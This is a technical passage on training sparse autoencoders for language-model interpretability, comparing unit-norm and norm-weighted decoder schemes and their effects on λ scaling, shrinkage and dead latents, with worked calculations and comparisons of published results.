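Some of these changes affect what λ means as well as how training proceeds. Averaging the squared error over n entries makes it n times smaller than summing it. On a layer with 512 neurons, λ = 0.01 under the October convention therefore gives the same balance between error and penalty as λ = 5.12 under the April convention. The right λ also depends on the scale of the data. If we multiply every activation vector by 10 and scale the SAE to match, the squared error grows 100-fold but the penalty only 10-fold, so λ must be ten times as large to keep the same balance. Anthropic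 scales the data so that a given λ means the same thing for language models of different sizes.

One recipe also trains on about 8.2 billion activation vectors (a million batches of 8,192), while the other trains on about 0.8 billion (200,000 batches of 4,096). The smaller figure is only the default, because Anthropic varied the number of steps with the size of the run.

The starting column length matters more than its place in a list of settings suggests. With the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder and the columns pointing in random directions, about half the latents fire on any input. Each latent's average contribution, taken over random directions, is ℓ²/(2n) times x, where ℓ is the column length. With m latents, the initial reconstruction is therefore about

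x̂ ≈ (mℓ²/2n) x.

For n = 512, ℓ = 0.1 and 131,072 latents, the factor is 1.28, so the SAE initially reconstructs its input fairly well, although with very dense activations. With about a million latents and the same ℓ, the factor is 10, and the squared error starts at about 85 times the input's squared length. This is consistent with Anthropic's observation that the initial reconstruction loss rises with the number of latents, which the team thought might cause problems in large enough SAEs.

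The factor equals one when ℓ = √(2n/m). For 512 neurons this gives a length of 0.5 with 4,096 latents, 0.09 with 131,072 and 0.03 with about a million. Anthropic chose lengths between 0.05 and 1 based on n and m, a method the team calls unprincipled. The formula may explain why such a range could have worked. It also suggests that a fixed length of 0.1 is a poor choice for the largest dictionaries.

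Gradient clipping, which shortens the gradient whenever its total length exceeds 1, may partly compensate for poor initialisation. Rescaling every gradient by the same constant doesn't change Adam's updates, so clipping matters mainly when gradient size varies from step to step. It prevents a few very large early gradients from dominating Adam's running averages. Anthropic suspected that better initialisation might make clipping unnecessary.

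Comparisons of loss across values of λ, dictionary sizes and language models informed Anthropic's belief that the free lengths and norm-weighted penalty mattered most. The team was generally interested in changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at roughly equal loss. But the update reports no run that isolates the new treatment of column lengths. The belief is also about loss, which the team was explicitly trying to lower, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not address whether a lower loss gives more useful latents.

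If the belief is right, the equivalence means that the benefit would have to come from the path of training: the speed at which columns turn, the absence of a leftover radial gradient, the growth of small latents, or an interaction with another setting. Initialisation is an obvious candidate for that other setting. A unit-norm SAE can start at the same function as the April SAEs if its initial weights are folded, but Bricken and colleagues started their encoders from unrelated random weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* offers some evidence that such interactions can be large. In its experiments on images of handwritten digits, L2 weight regularisation dramatically increased the agreement between random seeds when combined with tied initialisation and unit-norm columns.

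The new recipe was clearly usable at scale. Anthropic reports increasing the number of latents to "single digit millions without issues", with the loss falling consistently as the dictionary grew. The team dropped resampling because less than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. These results are good evidence for using the recipe as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the norm-weighted penalty in particular.

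Anthropic's later recipe, from January 2025, does not settle the question. In *Dictionary Learning Optimization Techniques*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues again say that they had not extensively ablated their decisions. They also changed the initialisation, which the page first gave as uniform between −1/n and 1/n and later corrected to uniform between −1/√n and 1/√n. For a layer with 512 neurons, the uncorrected version would have made the initial weights about 23 times too small.

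### Comparing activations and steering strengths

In an SAE with free column lengths, the activation f_i alone doesn't measure how much a latent adds to the reconstruction. Suppose latent A fires at 3 with a column of length 0.2, and latent B fires at 1 with a column of length 1.5. A has the higher activation, but its contribution has length 0.6, while B's has length 1.5. Sorting by activation can therefore rank latents in the wrong order unless one first folds the column lengths into the activations. This is presumably why Anthropic treats f_i‖d_i‖ as the latent's activation.

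The same problem affects steering, in which researchers change a latent's activation to influence the language model's behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, the October 2026 survey, writes such an edit as

h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the model's activation vector, D holds the decoder columns, and z and z′ are the latents' activations before and after the edit. Adding 5 to the activation of latent i moves h by 5d_i, a distance of 5‖d_i‖. For A this is a distance of 1, and for B it is 7.5. If B then has the larger effect on the model's output, the reason may be nothing more than the size of the push. The survey accordingly asks researchers to record how they normalised the decoder, because it changes the scale of the coefficients, and to match average sparsity, data and the way they insert the SAE into the model when comparing dictionaries.

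Some measurements don't depend on column length. Folding doesn't change whether or how often a latent fires, the direction of its column, or the ratio between its activations on two inputs. It also doesn't change the effect of multiplying an activation by a constant. In an experiment published alongside the April recipe, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic multiplied latents' activations by 0 or 2 and measured how much the language model's loss rose. The results would be identical in a folded SAE, because doubling f_i adds f_i d_i to the reconstruction, and folding leaves that product unchanged. To compare these edits with other kinds of perturbation, Lindsey matched the size of the change in the model's activation space, so these comparisons don't depend on column length either.

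If the SAE was trained on activation vectors multiplied by s, folding the column lengths still leaves its contributions s times as large as they would be in the language model's own units. Dividing the encoder and decoder biases by s and applying the SAE to the original data removes this factor. The activations and the reconstruction both shrink by a factor of s, since ReLU(w_i · x + b_i/s) equals ReLU(w_i · sx + b_i)/s. After folding and rescaling, an activation of 2 means that the latent adds a vector of length 2 to the model's own activation.

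### How current libraries handle column length

Software libraries differ in which scheme they make easy to use, and their settings don't always correspond to the choice as papers describe it.

OpenMOSS's *Models* documents a library for training SAEs and related dictionaries. Whenever a sparsity loss is switched on, the library uses the norm-weighted scheme, multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder column. It also has a method for folding, and by default it scales the data to an average length of √n, as Anthropic does.

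The sparsity loss includes the decoder column length whether `sparsity_include_decoder_norm` is on or off, so turning the setting off in a ReLU SAE would not give the plain L1 penalty. The setting is easy to misread because of its name and the accompanying explanation that it stops training from increasing decoder norms to lower the L1 loss. When on, as it is by default, it changes the encoder by multiplying each latent's input to the activation function by the column length, then dividing the result by the same length. This has no effect with ReLU, because ReLU(‖d_i‖z)/‖d_i‖ = ReLU(z), but it can matter for activation functions that compare latents with each other or with a threshold.

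The library can also constrain column lengths. The code in an earlier edition of OpenMOSS's *Models* does this in two ways. One sets every column to the chosen length, and the other shortens only the columns that exceed it, which is the older "at most one" rule from dictionary learning.

Decode Research's SAELens library mixes elements of both recipes. The sample run in its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the April 2024 values for λ, the learning rate, the warm-up and the final decay, and scales the data, but it also subtracts the decoder bias from the encoder's input, as Bricken and colleagues did. The guide describes the sparsity coefficient only as controlling an L1 penalty, so users have to check the code to see whether the penalty includes column lengths. The guide now labels SAEs with a standard L1 penalty a legacy architecture and recommends newer designs.

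Other tools and tutorials, including AI Safety Foundation's older library, keep the constraint. A training note by Stevens also recommends projecting the gradient and resetting the columns, and combines this with the gradient clipping from Anthropic's later recipe. Because recipes are mixed in so many ways, the name of a recipe or library is a poor guide to what an activation means. It is safer to compute the SAE's column lengths and fold the SAE if they differ from one.

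## Shrinkage under the two schemes

Folding makes an SAE's activations comparable with one another, but they are still too small. An L1 penalty falls whenever an active latent contributes less, so training settles on contributions smaller than those that would reconstruct the input best. This systematic underestimation is called *shrinkage*, or feature suppression. At the optimum, shrinkage is equally severe under the norm-weighted penalty and the unit-norm constraint.

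### One latent

Suppose the input is a single number, equal to 1 when some concept is present and 0 otherwise. The SAE has one latent, which fires only when the concept is present, and its decoder column has length one. If p is the latent's contribution, the loss on an input with the concept is

(1 − p)² + λp.

The slope of this expression is −2(1 − p) + λ, which is zero at

p = 1 − λ/2.

With λ = 1, the SAE therefore reconstructs 0.5 instead of 1, an example Rajamanoharan and colleagues also use. A contribution of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly and be just as sparse, since one latent is active either way. But its loss would be 1, compared with 0.75 for a contribution of 0.5.

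If the right contribution is g instead of 1, the same calculation gives g − λ/2, or zero if g is below λ/2. A latent that stays active therefore loses the same amount however strong it is. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, point out that this amount also doesn't depend on how often the concept occurs, because the frequency multiplies both the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. They compare the effect to the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Statisticians have long known that the Lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

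### Several latents

If the active latents have orthogonal decoder columns, the squared error splits into a separate term for each latent, and the penalty shrinks each latent's contribution by λ/2. With λ = 1, the effect on four latents would be as follows.

| Right contribution | Contribution after shrinkage | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 62.5% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% |

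Weak latents lose a larger share of their contribution than strong ones, and any contribution below λ/2 becomes zero. Shrinkage therefore changes the relative sizes of contributions as well as their overall scale, so multiplying the whole reconstruction by a constant can't undo it.

An encoder can produce these values exactly if each of its rows equals the corresponding decoder column and each bias is −λ/2, because each latent then computes ReLU(g − λ/2). The bias makes the SAE sparse by keeping latents at zero on weak inputs, but it also subtracts the same amount on strong inputs, where this doesn't increase sparsity.

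In a real dictionary the columns overlap, so shrinkage is no longer the same for every latent. If two active latents have columns with cosine similarity ρ, each shrinks by λ/(2(1 + ρ)), as long as both stay active. With λ = 1, that is about 0.33 each at ρ = 0.5 and 1 each at ρ = −0.5. Each latent shrinks less when the columns point in similar directions, because the two share the shrinkage, and more when the columns partly cancel, because the same reconstruction then needs larger contributions.

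### The norm-weighted penalty gives the same answer

Now let the decoder column have any length and use the norm-weighted penalty, λf‖d‖. The contribution is p = f‖d‖, so the loss on an input with the concept is again (1 − p)² + λp, and the optimum is again p = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1 and a column of length 0.1, the activation is 5 and the contribution is 0.5. Folding the column's length into the activation changes it from 5 to 0.5, the same value as in the unit-norm SAE. The calculations for several latents carry over in the same way because the two schemes have the same minima.

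The change of scheme therefore could not have eliminated shrinkage, and Anthropic's April 2024 update lists it as "an area for improvement", alongside initialisation.

### Is the unit-norm constraint to blame?

The unit-norm constraint does not contribute to shrinkage, and freeing the columns under a norm-weighted penalty does not relieve it. The constraint can appear responsible because, when every column has length one and very few latents are active, the sum of the activations is close to the length of the reconstruction, so the plain L1 penalty roughly penalizes long reconstructions.

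The first half of this argument is right, but the second half is true only in a sense that makes the penalty useless. If we free the column but keep the plain L1 penalty, the penalty per unit of contribution is λ/ℓ for a latent with a column of length ℓ, and its optimal contribution becomes 1 − λ/(2ℓ). With λ = 1 and a column of length 100, the latent contributes 0.995, so shrinkage almost disappears. But the threshold below which latents vanish also falls from 0.5 to 0.005, so the SAE keeps contributions a hundred times weaker, many of which may be noise. Restoring the old threshold would take λ = 100, which would also bring back the old shrinkage. The norm-weighted penalty closes this same rescaling loophole, just as the constraint does.

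An SAE can leave its decoder column norms unconstrained and still have little shrinkage if something else stops it from lowering the penalty by scaling activations down and columns up. For example, it could cap activations at one and add noise before the activation function, which would make tiny activations unreliable. The column norms would then set the size of each latent's contribution, and the penalty would approximate the number of active latents.

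### How large shrinkage is in practice

Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in SAEs for each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Each SAE had 2,048 latents and unit-norm decoder columns, and they trained it for six passes through 100 million tokens of web text. Their formula divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, so the predicted shrinkage per latent is λ × 512/2, or about 0.5 at their setting of λ = 0.002.

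On average, the ratio of a reconstruction's length to its input's length was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the sixth.

This ratio overstates shrinkage, though. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of the 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, shows that an imperfect SAE must produce reconstructions shorter than its inputs even without shrinkage. For example, an SAE that captures 80% of the input's squared length perfectly and misses the rest has a length ratio of about 0.89, although none of its latents is too weak.

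They therefore use a different measure, the *relative reconstruction bias*:

γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / E[x̂ · x],

where E is the average over inputs. The best single factor by which to multiply the reconstructions is 1/γ, so γ is 1 for an unbiased SAE and below 1 if there is shrinkage. The one-latent example with λ = 1 has γ = 0.5.

Every L1-trained SAE at a minimum of its loss has γ below 1, whether or not its columns are orthogonal. At a minimum, scaling all the activations up slightly must leave the loss unchanged to first order, and the average error must be zero, or else a change in the decoder bias would help. Together these conditions give

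γ = E[‖x̂‖²] / (E[‖x̂‖²] + (λ/2)E[P]),

where P is the sum of all the latents' contributions on one input. The formula holds under both schemes, because each of them penalises exactly λP.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report γ for many unit-norm SAEs with 196,608 latents, trained on Google's Gemma-7B. The table shows six of these SAEs, all trained on the layer 20 residual stream, the model's main running activation vector.

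| L0 | Latents alive | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 92.5% | 0.773 |
| 16.0 | 99.2% | 0.810 |
| 21.3 | 99.6% | 0.824 |
| 46.4 | 99.9% | 0.874 |
| 49.4 | 8.6% | 0.983 |
| 50.3 | 9.5% | 2.179 |

Where most latents are alive, shrinkage is substantial and gets worse as the SAE becomes sparser. At an L0 of 10.4, the reconstructions need to be about 29% longer to correct for it. Attention outputs at layer 6 show the same pattern, with γ rising from 0.72 at an L0 of 15.4 to 0.846 at an L0 of 54.6.

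The runs in the last two rows used weaker penalties, which should bring γ closer to 1, so they are not evidence that dead latents eliminate shrinkage. A value of 2.179 means the reconstructions are more than twice as long as they should be, which can't happen at a minimum of the training loss. Either training had not converged or the held-out data differed from the training data.

Even in a healthy SAE, γ is a poor measure of how much weak latents shrink, because it depends on squared lengths and so is dominated by strong contributions. The four orthogonal latents above have a combined γ of about 0.88, but the third has lost 62.5% of its contribution and the fourth has lost all of it.

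Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested the activations more directly by training 128-latent SAEs on a toy model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. For 5,000 held-out activation vectors, Bal kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searched for the latent activations that gave the lowest error. These were on average 22.5% higher than the original activations in an L1 SAE with an L0 of 4.23. In a TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest activations and has no sparsity penalty, the average change was −0.05%.

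The search reduced the squared error by 91.2% in the L1 SAE but also by 64.8% in the TopK SAE. Much of the improvement was therefore unrelated to shrinkage, because a one-layer encoder estimates individual activations inaccurately even when no sparsity penalty shrinks them. The consistent upward shift is better evidence of shrinkage. The comparison used a toy setting and only one L1 SAE, so the 22.5% figure may not carry over to language models, but the direction agrees with the Gemma-7B results.

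Apparently no one has published a direct comparison of shrinkage under the two norm schemes. Wright and Sharkey used unit-norm columns, as did Rajamanoharan and colleagues, and Anthropic's April 2024 update gives no figure for shrinkage. Researchers could fill this gap by reporting both γ and L0 for paired runs that differ only in the treatment of column length.

### Fine-tuning after training

If the penalty causes shrinkage, one can try removing it after the SAE has learned sparse activations. Wright and Sharkey took their trained SAEs, gave each latent an extra scale factor between encoder and decoder, and continued training on the reconstruction error alone. They froze the encoder, so the same latents still fired on the same inputs. When they let the encoder train too, far more latents became active, presumably because the encoder was no longer penalized for letting weak inputs through.

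| What they trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in the perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and decoder bias | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Scale factors and whole decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |
| Original SAE, penalty kept | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. The gap is the increase in perplexity when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations. The figures are averages over the six layers.

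Scaling a feature's activation f by s has the same effect as scaling its decoder column d by s, since s·f·d equals f·(s·d). Training the scale factors is therefore equivalent to removing the unit-norm constraint. This is safe once the penalty is gone, because longer columns then only correct the features' contributions. Folding the column norms into the activations can then restore unit length.

Fine-tuning the whole decoder also gives an estimate of how much of the short reconstruction length was due to shrinkage. With the encoder frozen and no penalty, this is an ordinary linear regression, which leaves no overall bias once it converges. The average length ratio in the first five layers rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. By this estimate, shrinkage accounts for about 45% to 80% of the original shortfall, depending on the layer, and the rest comes from information that the active latents don't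 carry. The sixth layer suggests that the ratio is an unreliable measure. Its ratio started at 0.995, yet fine-tuning cut its squared error by 12%, more than in any other layer.

The corrections only partly match the theory. If every latent loses a constant amount of activation, weak latents should need larger scale factors. In the fifth layer they did, with a correlation of −0.71 between a latent's scale factor and the logarithm of its activation strength. The absolute increase in activation was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08), also as predicted. But firing frequency should not have mattered, and its logarithm had a correlation of 0.79 with the scale factor and 0.57 with the absolute increase. Overlap between columns could be one reason, since frequent latents often fire alongside others, though Wright and Sharkey didn't test this.

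Anthropic thought this kind of fine-tuning might plausibly help the April 2024 SAEs but did not use it.

### Changing the penalty or the encoder

Fine-tuning comes after the penalty has shaped the dictionary. An alternative is to train with a penalty that barely affects strong activations. If the penalty is λ times some function of the contribution, it reduces a latent's contribution by λ/2 times that function's slope. L1 has a slope of 1 everywhere. Tanh rises almost as steeply near zero but levels off, and its slope at 3 is only about 0.01. With λ = 1, a latent that should contribute 3 would lose about 0.005 under a tanh penalty and 0.5 under L1.

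When column lengths are unconstrained, an SAE can also lower a penalty on tanh(f) by shrinking f and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Penalizing tanh(f‖d‖) instead prevents this. Less shrinkage doesn't guarantee better latents, however. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on a tanh penalty when they caution that L0 and reconstruction fidelity give an incomplete picture of an SAE's quality.

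The Gated SAE addresses shrinkage by separating two jobs that a standard encoder does with a single bias. One part of the encoder determines which latents are active, and the penalty applies only to that part. Another part estimates how strongly they are active. On the neuron activations of a one-layer language model, γ stayed close to 1 for Gated SAEs across the range of sparsity, while for standard SAEs it fell further below 1 as λ rose. The result also held on the larger Pythia-2.8B.

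To test whether correcting the activations was enough, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a standard SAE's encoder and decoder directions and trained only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap in reconstruction quality between standard and Gated SAEs. The L1 penalty had apparently also led training to worse directions, which rescaling could not fix. The October 2026 survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* makes the related point that even when shrinkage is reduced, correlated inputs can make it unclear which dictionary is the true one.

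The damage to the decoder itself may be modest. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders with a stronger algorithm for choosing activations, Gated decoders were slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best standard decoder performed almost as well as the best Gated one. That standard decoder came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, trained with a much weaker sparsity penalty than the sparser SAEs that researchers usually want to interpret.

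## Dead latents under the two schemes

The L1 penalty makes latents activate too weakly, and it can also stop a latent from firing at all. Once a ReLU latent outputs zero on every input, gradient descent can't reactivate it, whether the decoder columns are constrained to unit norm or the penalty is weighted by their norms. The choice between the schemes can still affect how many latents die.

### Why a dead latent stays dead

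Let r = x − x̂ be the *residual*, the part of the input that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and let u_i be latent i's decoder column divided by its length. On an input where the latent fires, the norm-weighted loss has these gradients:

encoder bias: ‖d_i‖(λ − 2u_i · r)

encoder row: ‖d_i‖(λ − 2u_i · r)x

decoder column: f_i(λu_i − 2r)

Under the unit-norm constraint with a plain L1 penalty, ‖d_i‖ is one and the column's gradient is just −2f_i r.

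On an input where a latent doesn't fire, the gradients for its encoder parameters and decoder column are zero under both schemes. The ReLU is flat there, so a small change to the encoder leaves the activation f_i at zero. Changing the column also has no effect, because f_i multiplies the column in the reconstruction and the column's norm in the norm-weighted penalty. A latent that fires on no input therefore gets no gradient from the reconstruction error or from either penalty.

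Two small effects can still move a dead latent. Adam's running average of past gradients keeps changing the latent's weights for about ten steps after it last fires. In the October 2023 setup, the encoder subtracts the decoder bias from its input, so changes in that bias slightly shift the latent's pre-activation. The April 2024 encoder takes x directly as input, which removes the second effect.

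### What silences a latent

Under both schemes, when a latent fires on an input, a gradient update lowers its activation if u_i · r is below λ/2 and raises it otherwise. To stay alive, a latent needs enough inputs on which the rest of the SAE leaves more than λ/2 unexplained along the latent's decoder column.

With Anthropic's usual April settings, λ is 5, so the threshold is 2.5. The input vectors have an average length of √n, so their dot product with a random direction is typically about 1 in size. A latent whose column points in a random direction would seldom pass the threshold, even if no other latent reconstructed any of the input. Once other latents explain 80% of the input's squared length, the dot product with the remainder is typically only about 0.45. These figures are rough, because real activations are larger in some directions than in others, but they fit Anthropic's diagnosis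 from February 2024. The team described "a constant struggle" with the penalty killing off latents before they find a useful direction.

Whether a latent survives depends in effect on which of two updates acts faster. One turns the latent's decoder column towards whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct on the inputs where the latent fires, and the other lowers the latent's activation. Free column lengths could help, since an Adam step turns a short column further than one of length 1. Nobody appears to have tested whether this prevents latents from dying. A higher decoder learning rate might have the same effect for unit-norm columns.

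The loss is also lowest when some latents never fire, namely those for concepts whose correct contribution is always below λ/2.

### Resampling and ghost gradients

Since training can't revive dead latents, Bricken and colleagues replaced their weights during the run. Their resampling procedure has six steps:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every latent that has not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
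2. Compute the loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with three times the loss has nine times the chance of selection.
4. For each dead latent, draw one input, scale it to length one and use it as the new decoder column.
5. Point the encoder row in the same direction, with 0.2 times the average length of the living latents' encoder rows, and set the encoder bias to zero.
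6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

A resampled latent starts by pointing at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. Its short encoder row makes it fire only weakly on similar inputs, which limits the disturbance to the rest of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues found that this method worked better than no resampling or giving dead latents new random weights. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. All four rounds of resampling fall in the first tenth of a million-step run, so a latent that dies later stays dead.

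The resampling procedure would need to change for SAEs with free column lengths. Suppose the living latents have encoder rows and decoder columns of length 0.1. An input of length 1 along the encoder row then produces a contribution of about 0.01, ignoring the bias. A resampled latent with a row of length 0.02 and a column of length 1 would contribute 0.02, which is twice as much as a living latent instead of a fifth as much. Giving the new column the average column length would fix this.

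Ghost gradients, which Anthropic introduced in January 2024, add a loss term for latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens. The term trains these latents to predict the autoencoder's reconstruction error, using an exponential function in place of the ReLU. The exponential's slope is always positive, so the latents get a gradient even when their ReLU activation is zero.

At first, ghost gradients left very few dead latents, often none. By February, Anthropic was less confident in them, having seen a big improvement on one-layer language models but little difference on larger ones. It had also found a bug that applied the ghost gradient term to every latent at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. In March, Anthropic reported that other changes and bug fixes had superseded several of its earlier interventions. By April, neither resampling nor ghost gradients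 lowered the loss of its autoencoders.

### How the definition changes the count

Definitions of a dead latent differ in how long it must go without firing, and this matters most for latents that fire very rarely. For each definition, the table shows the chance that a latent that fires on one input in 10 million would not fire during the required period, assuming its firings are independent.

| Definition | Period of silence | Chance of counting as dead |
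|---|---|---|
| *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test of SAEs on synthetic data | 1 million inputs | 90% |
| Anthropic, for ghost gradients | 2 million inputs | 82% |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 10 million inputs | 37% |
| Bricken and colleagues | about 100 million inputs | under 0.01% |

In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one input in 10 million. They call such a group the *ultralow density cluster*. Almost none of its latents were interpretable, and more of them died with longer training. A count of dead latents can therefore rise because latents that were already useless have stopped firing altogether. The count is also ambiguous in the *SynthSAEBench* experiments, where latents counted as dead still fired occasionally.

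Other definitions use a minimum firing rate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives 0.01% of inputs as an example and adds that the threshold should depend on the setting. In the replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Nanda found no dead latents, but more than half fired on less than 0.01% of inputs and would count as dead at that threshold. A cutoff of 0.01% can also discard useful latents. In the SAE with the ultralow density cluster at one in 10 million, many latents outside the cluster fired on about one input in 100,000, and Bricken and colleagues found almost all latents outside it interpretable.

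### Dead fractions with the norm-weighted penalty

Anthropic reported under 1% dead latents for the April 2024 recipe, which used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. This looks like a real improvement on the 2023 setup, in which most latents of very wide SAEs ended up in the ultralow density cluster. If the new SAEs had a cluster of latents firing on one in 10 million tokens, about 37% of that cluster would count as dead, so it could contain at most about 3% of all latents.

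The figure did not hold for larger SAEs on a larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model, using the norm-weighted loss with λ = 5. It counted latents as dead if they were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

Brzozowski and Chung later used the norm-weighted penalty throughout *Aligned Training*. About 20% of the latents were dead in their standard ReLU SAEs, which had a much smaller dictionary of about 4,000 latents. They trained the SAEs on activations for 50 million tokens from two small language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.

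| SAEs | Latents | λ | Definition of dead | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Various, up to several million | Usually 5 | Silent for 10 million samples | Under 1% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1,048,576 | 5 | Silent over 10 million tokens | About 2% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4,194,304 | 5 | Silent over 10 million tokens | About 35% |
| Templeton and colleagues | 33,554,432 | 5 | Silent over 10 million tokens | About 65% |
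| Brzozowski and Chung | About 4,000 | 0.025 to 0.07 | Never active | About 20% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Brzozowski and Chung describe dead latents as those that never activate, which in practice must mean never on some finite sample of inputs. Their λ of 0.07 could be weaker or stronger than Anthropic's 5, depending on the scale of the activations and whether the code sums or averages the squared error. Their 50 million tokens are also about a sixteenth of the 0.8 billion activation vectors in Anthropic's default run.

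Even the three Claude SAEs are hard to compare. Each has fewer than 300 active latents on an average token, so the typical latent must fire less often as the number of live latents grows. A fixed sample of 10 million tokens is then more likely to miss rare but useful latents. Some of the 65% counted as dead may be such latents, but we can't tell how many from the percentage alone.

Still, the results show that the norm-weighted penalty does not prevent dead latents by itself. The clearer evidence is Brzozowski and Chung's baseline, which had many dead latents without an extreme dictionary size. In January 2024, before the change of scheme, Anthropic found that the dead fraction grew with dictionary size and could easily pass 50% in very large SAEs, even with resampling. The largest Claude SAE, published four months later and trained with the norm-weighted penalty, also had more than half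 its latents dead.

The percentages imply that the larger dictionaries still had more live latents, with about 1.0 million in the smallest Claude SAE, 2.7 million in the middle one and 11.7 million in the largest. But training compute grows with the total number of latents, so much of the extra compute went to latents that ended up dead. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce this waste.

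SAEs trained with the unit-norm constraint can have few dead latents. Among Rajamanoharan and colleagues' unit-norm SAEs on Gemma-7B, the share of dead latents ranged from under 1% to over 90%. This variation within one scheme suggests that other training choices matter a great deal.

More recent work doesn't settle the comparison at scale. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, so the millions in the title are apparently a total across many SAEs. Its penalty counts active latents, so it doesn't depend on the length of decoder columns. The evaluation focuses on reconstruction, recovery of the language model's performance and steering, and doesn't give a fraction of dead latents to compare with Anthropic's.

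### Tied initialisation and the warm-up of λ

The April recipe made several changes that could keep latents alive. The one with the best evidence is initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* attributes most of the reduction in dead latents in a 2-million-latent experiment to this tied initialisation together with an auxiliary loss, which a later Anthropic summary describes as a variant of ghost gradients. The SAEs in that experiment have no L1 penalty, so norm weighting can't explain the improvement.

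The λ/2 threshold may explain why tied initialisation helps. A tied latent with no bias fires when the input has a positive component along its own decoder column. If the data are spread evenly over directions and the SAE still reconstructs little of the input, u_i · r averages about 0.8 on the inputs where the latent fires, compared with about zero for a latent whose encoder row is unrelated to its column. Training therefore tends to strengthen the tied latent when λ is below about 1.6, whereas any positive λ tends to weaken the untied one until its column turns toward the inputs that activate it.

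The warm-up of λ therefore also gives latents time to learn useful directions under a weak penalty. In Anthropic's default run, λ rises from zero to 5 over 10,000 steps, so this period lasts until about step 3,200, when λ passes 1.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists poor initialisation and too strong a penalty early in training among the causes of dead latents. It also names a cause that neither change removes: once some latents capture the common patterns, the remaining ones have difficulty becoming useful.

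A warm-up alone doesn't prevent dead latents, though. Brzozowski and Chung raised their penalty over 5,000 steps, about a fifth of their training run, and still had about 20% dead latents. Keeping the encoder and decoder tied throughout training reduced that fraction but worsened reconstruction. Their method, aligned training, constrains the two more loosely and brought the dead fraction close to zero. Since their baseline already used the norm-weighted penalty, this improvement must come from something other than closing the rescaling loophole.

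Tied initialisation may even kill latents in very large dictionaries. For a layer with 4,096 entries and columns of length 0.05, the shortest in Anthropic's range, the initial reconstruction would be about 0.3 times the input with a million latents, 1.3 times with 4 million and 10 times with 34 million. When the reconstruction exceeds the input, the residual points in the opposite direction to the input, and the first updates reduce the activations of active latents. This would fit the rising fractions of dead latents in the Claude SAEs, but Anthropic has not published Sonnet's layer width, and nobody has shown that overshooting the input early in training kills latents.

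### Learning rate and amount of data

Bricken and colleagues found more dead latents when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, the data were repetitive or training ran for too many steps. The choice of optimiser also affected the number of dead latents. The April recipe used smaller batches than theirs, which could have raised the dead fraction, but by default it ran for a fifth as many steps, which could have lowered it.

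Adam makes the learning rate especially important for rare latents. If a latent has not fired for so long that both of Adam's running averages for it are close to zero, and it then fires in one batch, even a small gradient can cause a large update. With Adam's usual settings, the next step changes each affected weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate, and later steps bring the total change to about 32 times the learning rate. If these updates lower the latent's activation, a single batch can considerably damage a weak latent. Brzozowski and Chung's learning rate of 0.0003 is six times Anthropic's default from April 2024, which may help explain why so many of their latents died.

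Too little data more plausibly explains the dead latents in the large Claude SAEs. A concept that appears once in 10 million tokens would appear about 80 times in 0.8 billion tokens but only five times in 50 million. Templeton and colleagues chose the training length of their largest SAE to minimise the loss for a fixed amount of computation. As computation increased, they found that the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, so larger SAEs trained this way get less data per latent.

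This explanation fits Brzozowski and Chung's baseline less well. Their smallest SAEs were trained on about 12,000 tokens per latent, compared with about 6,000 in the runs with 131,072 latents that Anthropic reported in April 2024. There should also be enough common concepts to fill a dictionary of about 4,000 latents without rare ones.

### The data and the encoder's bias

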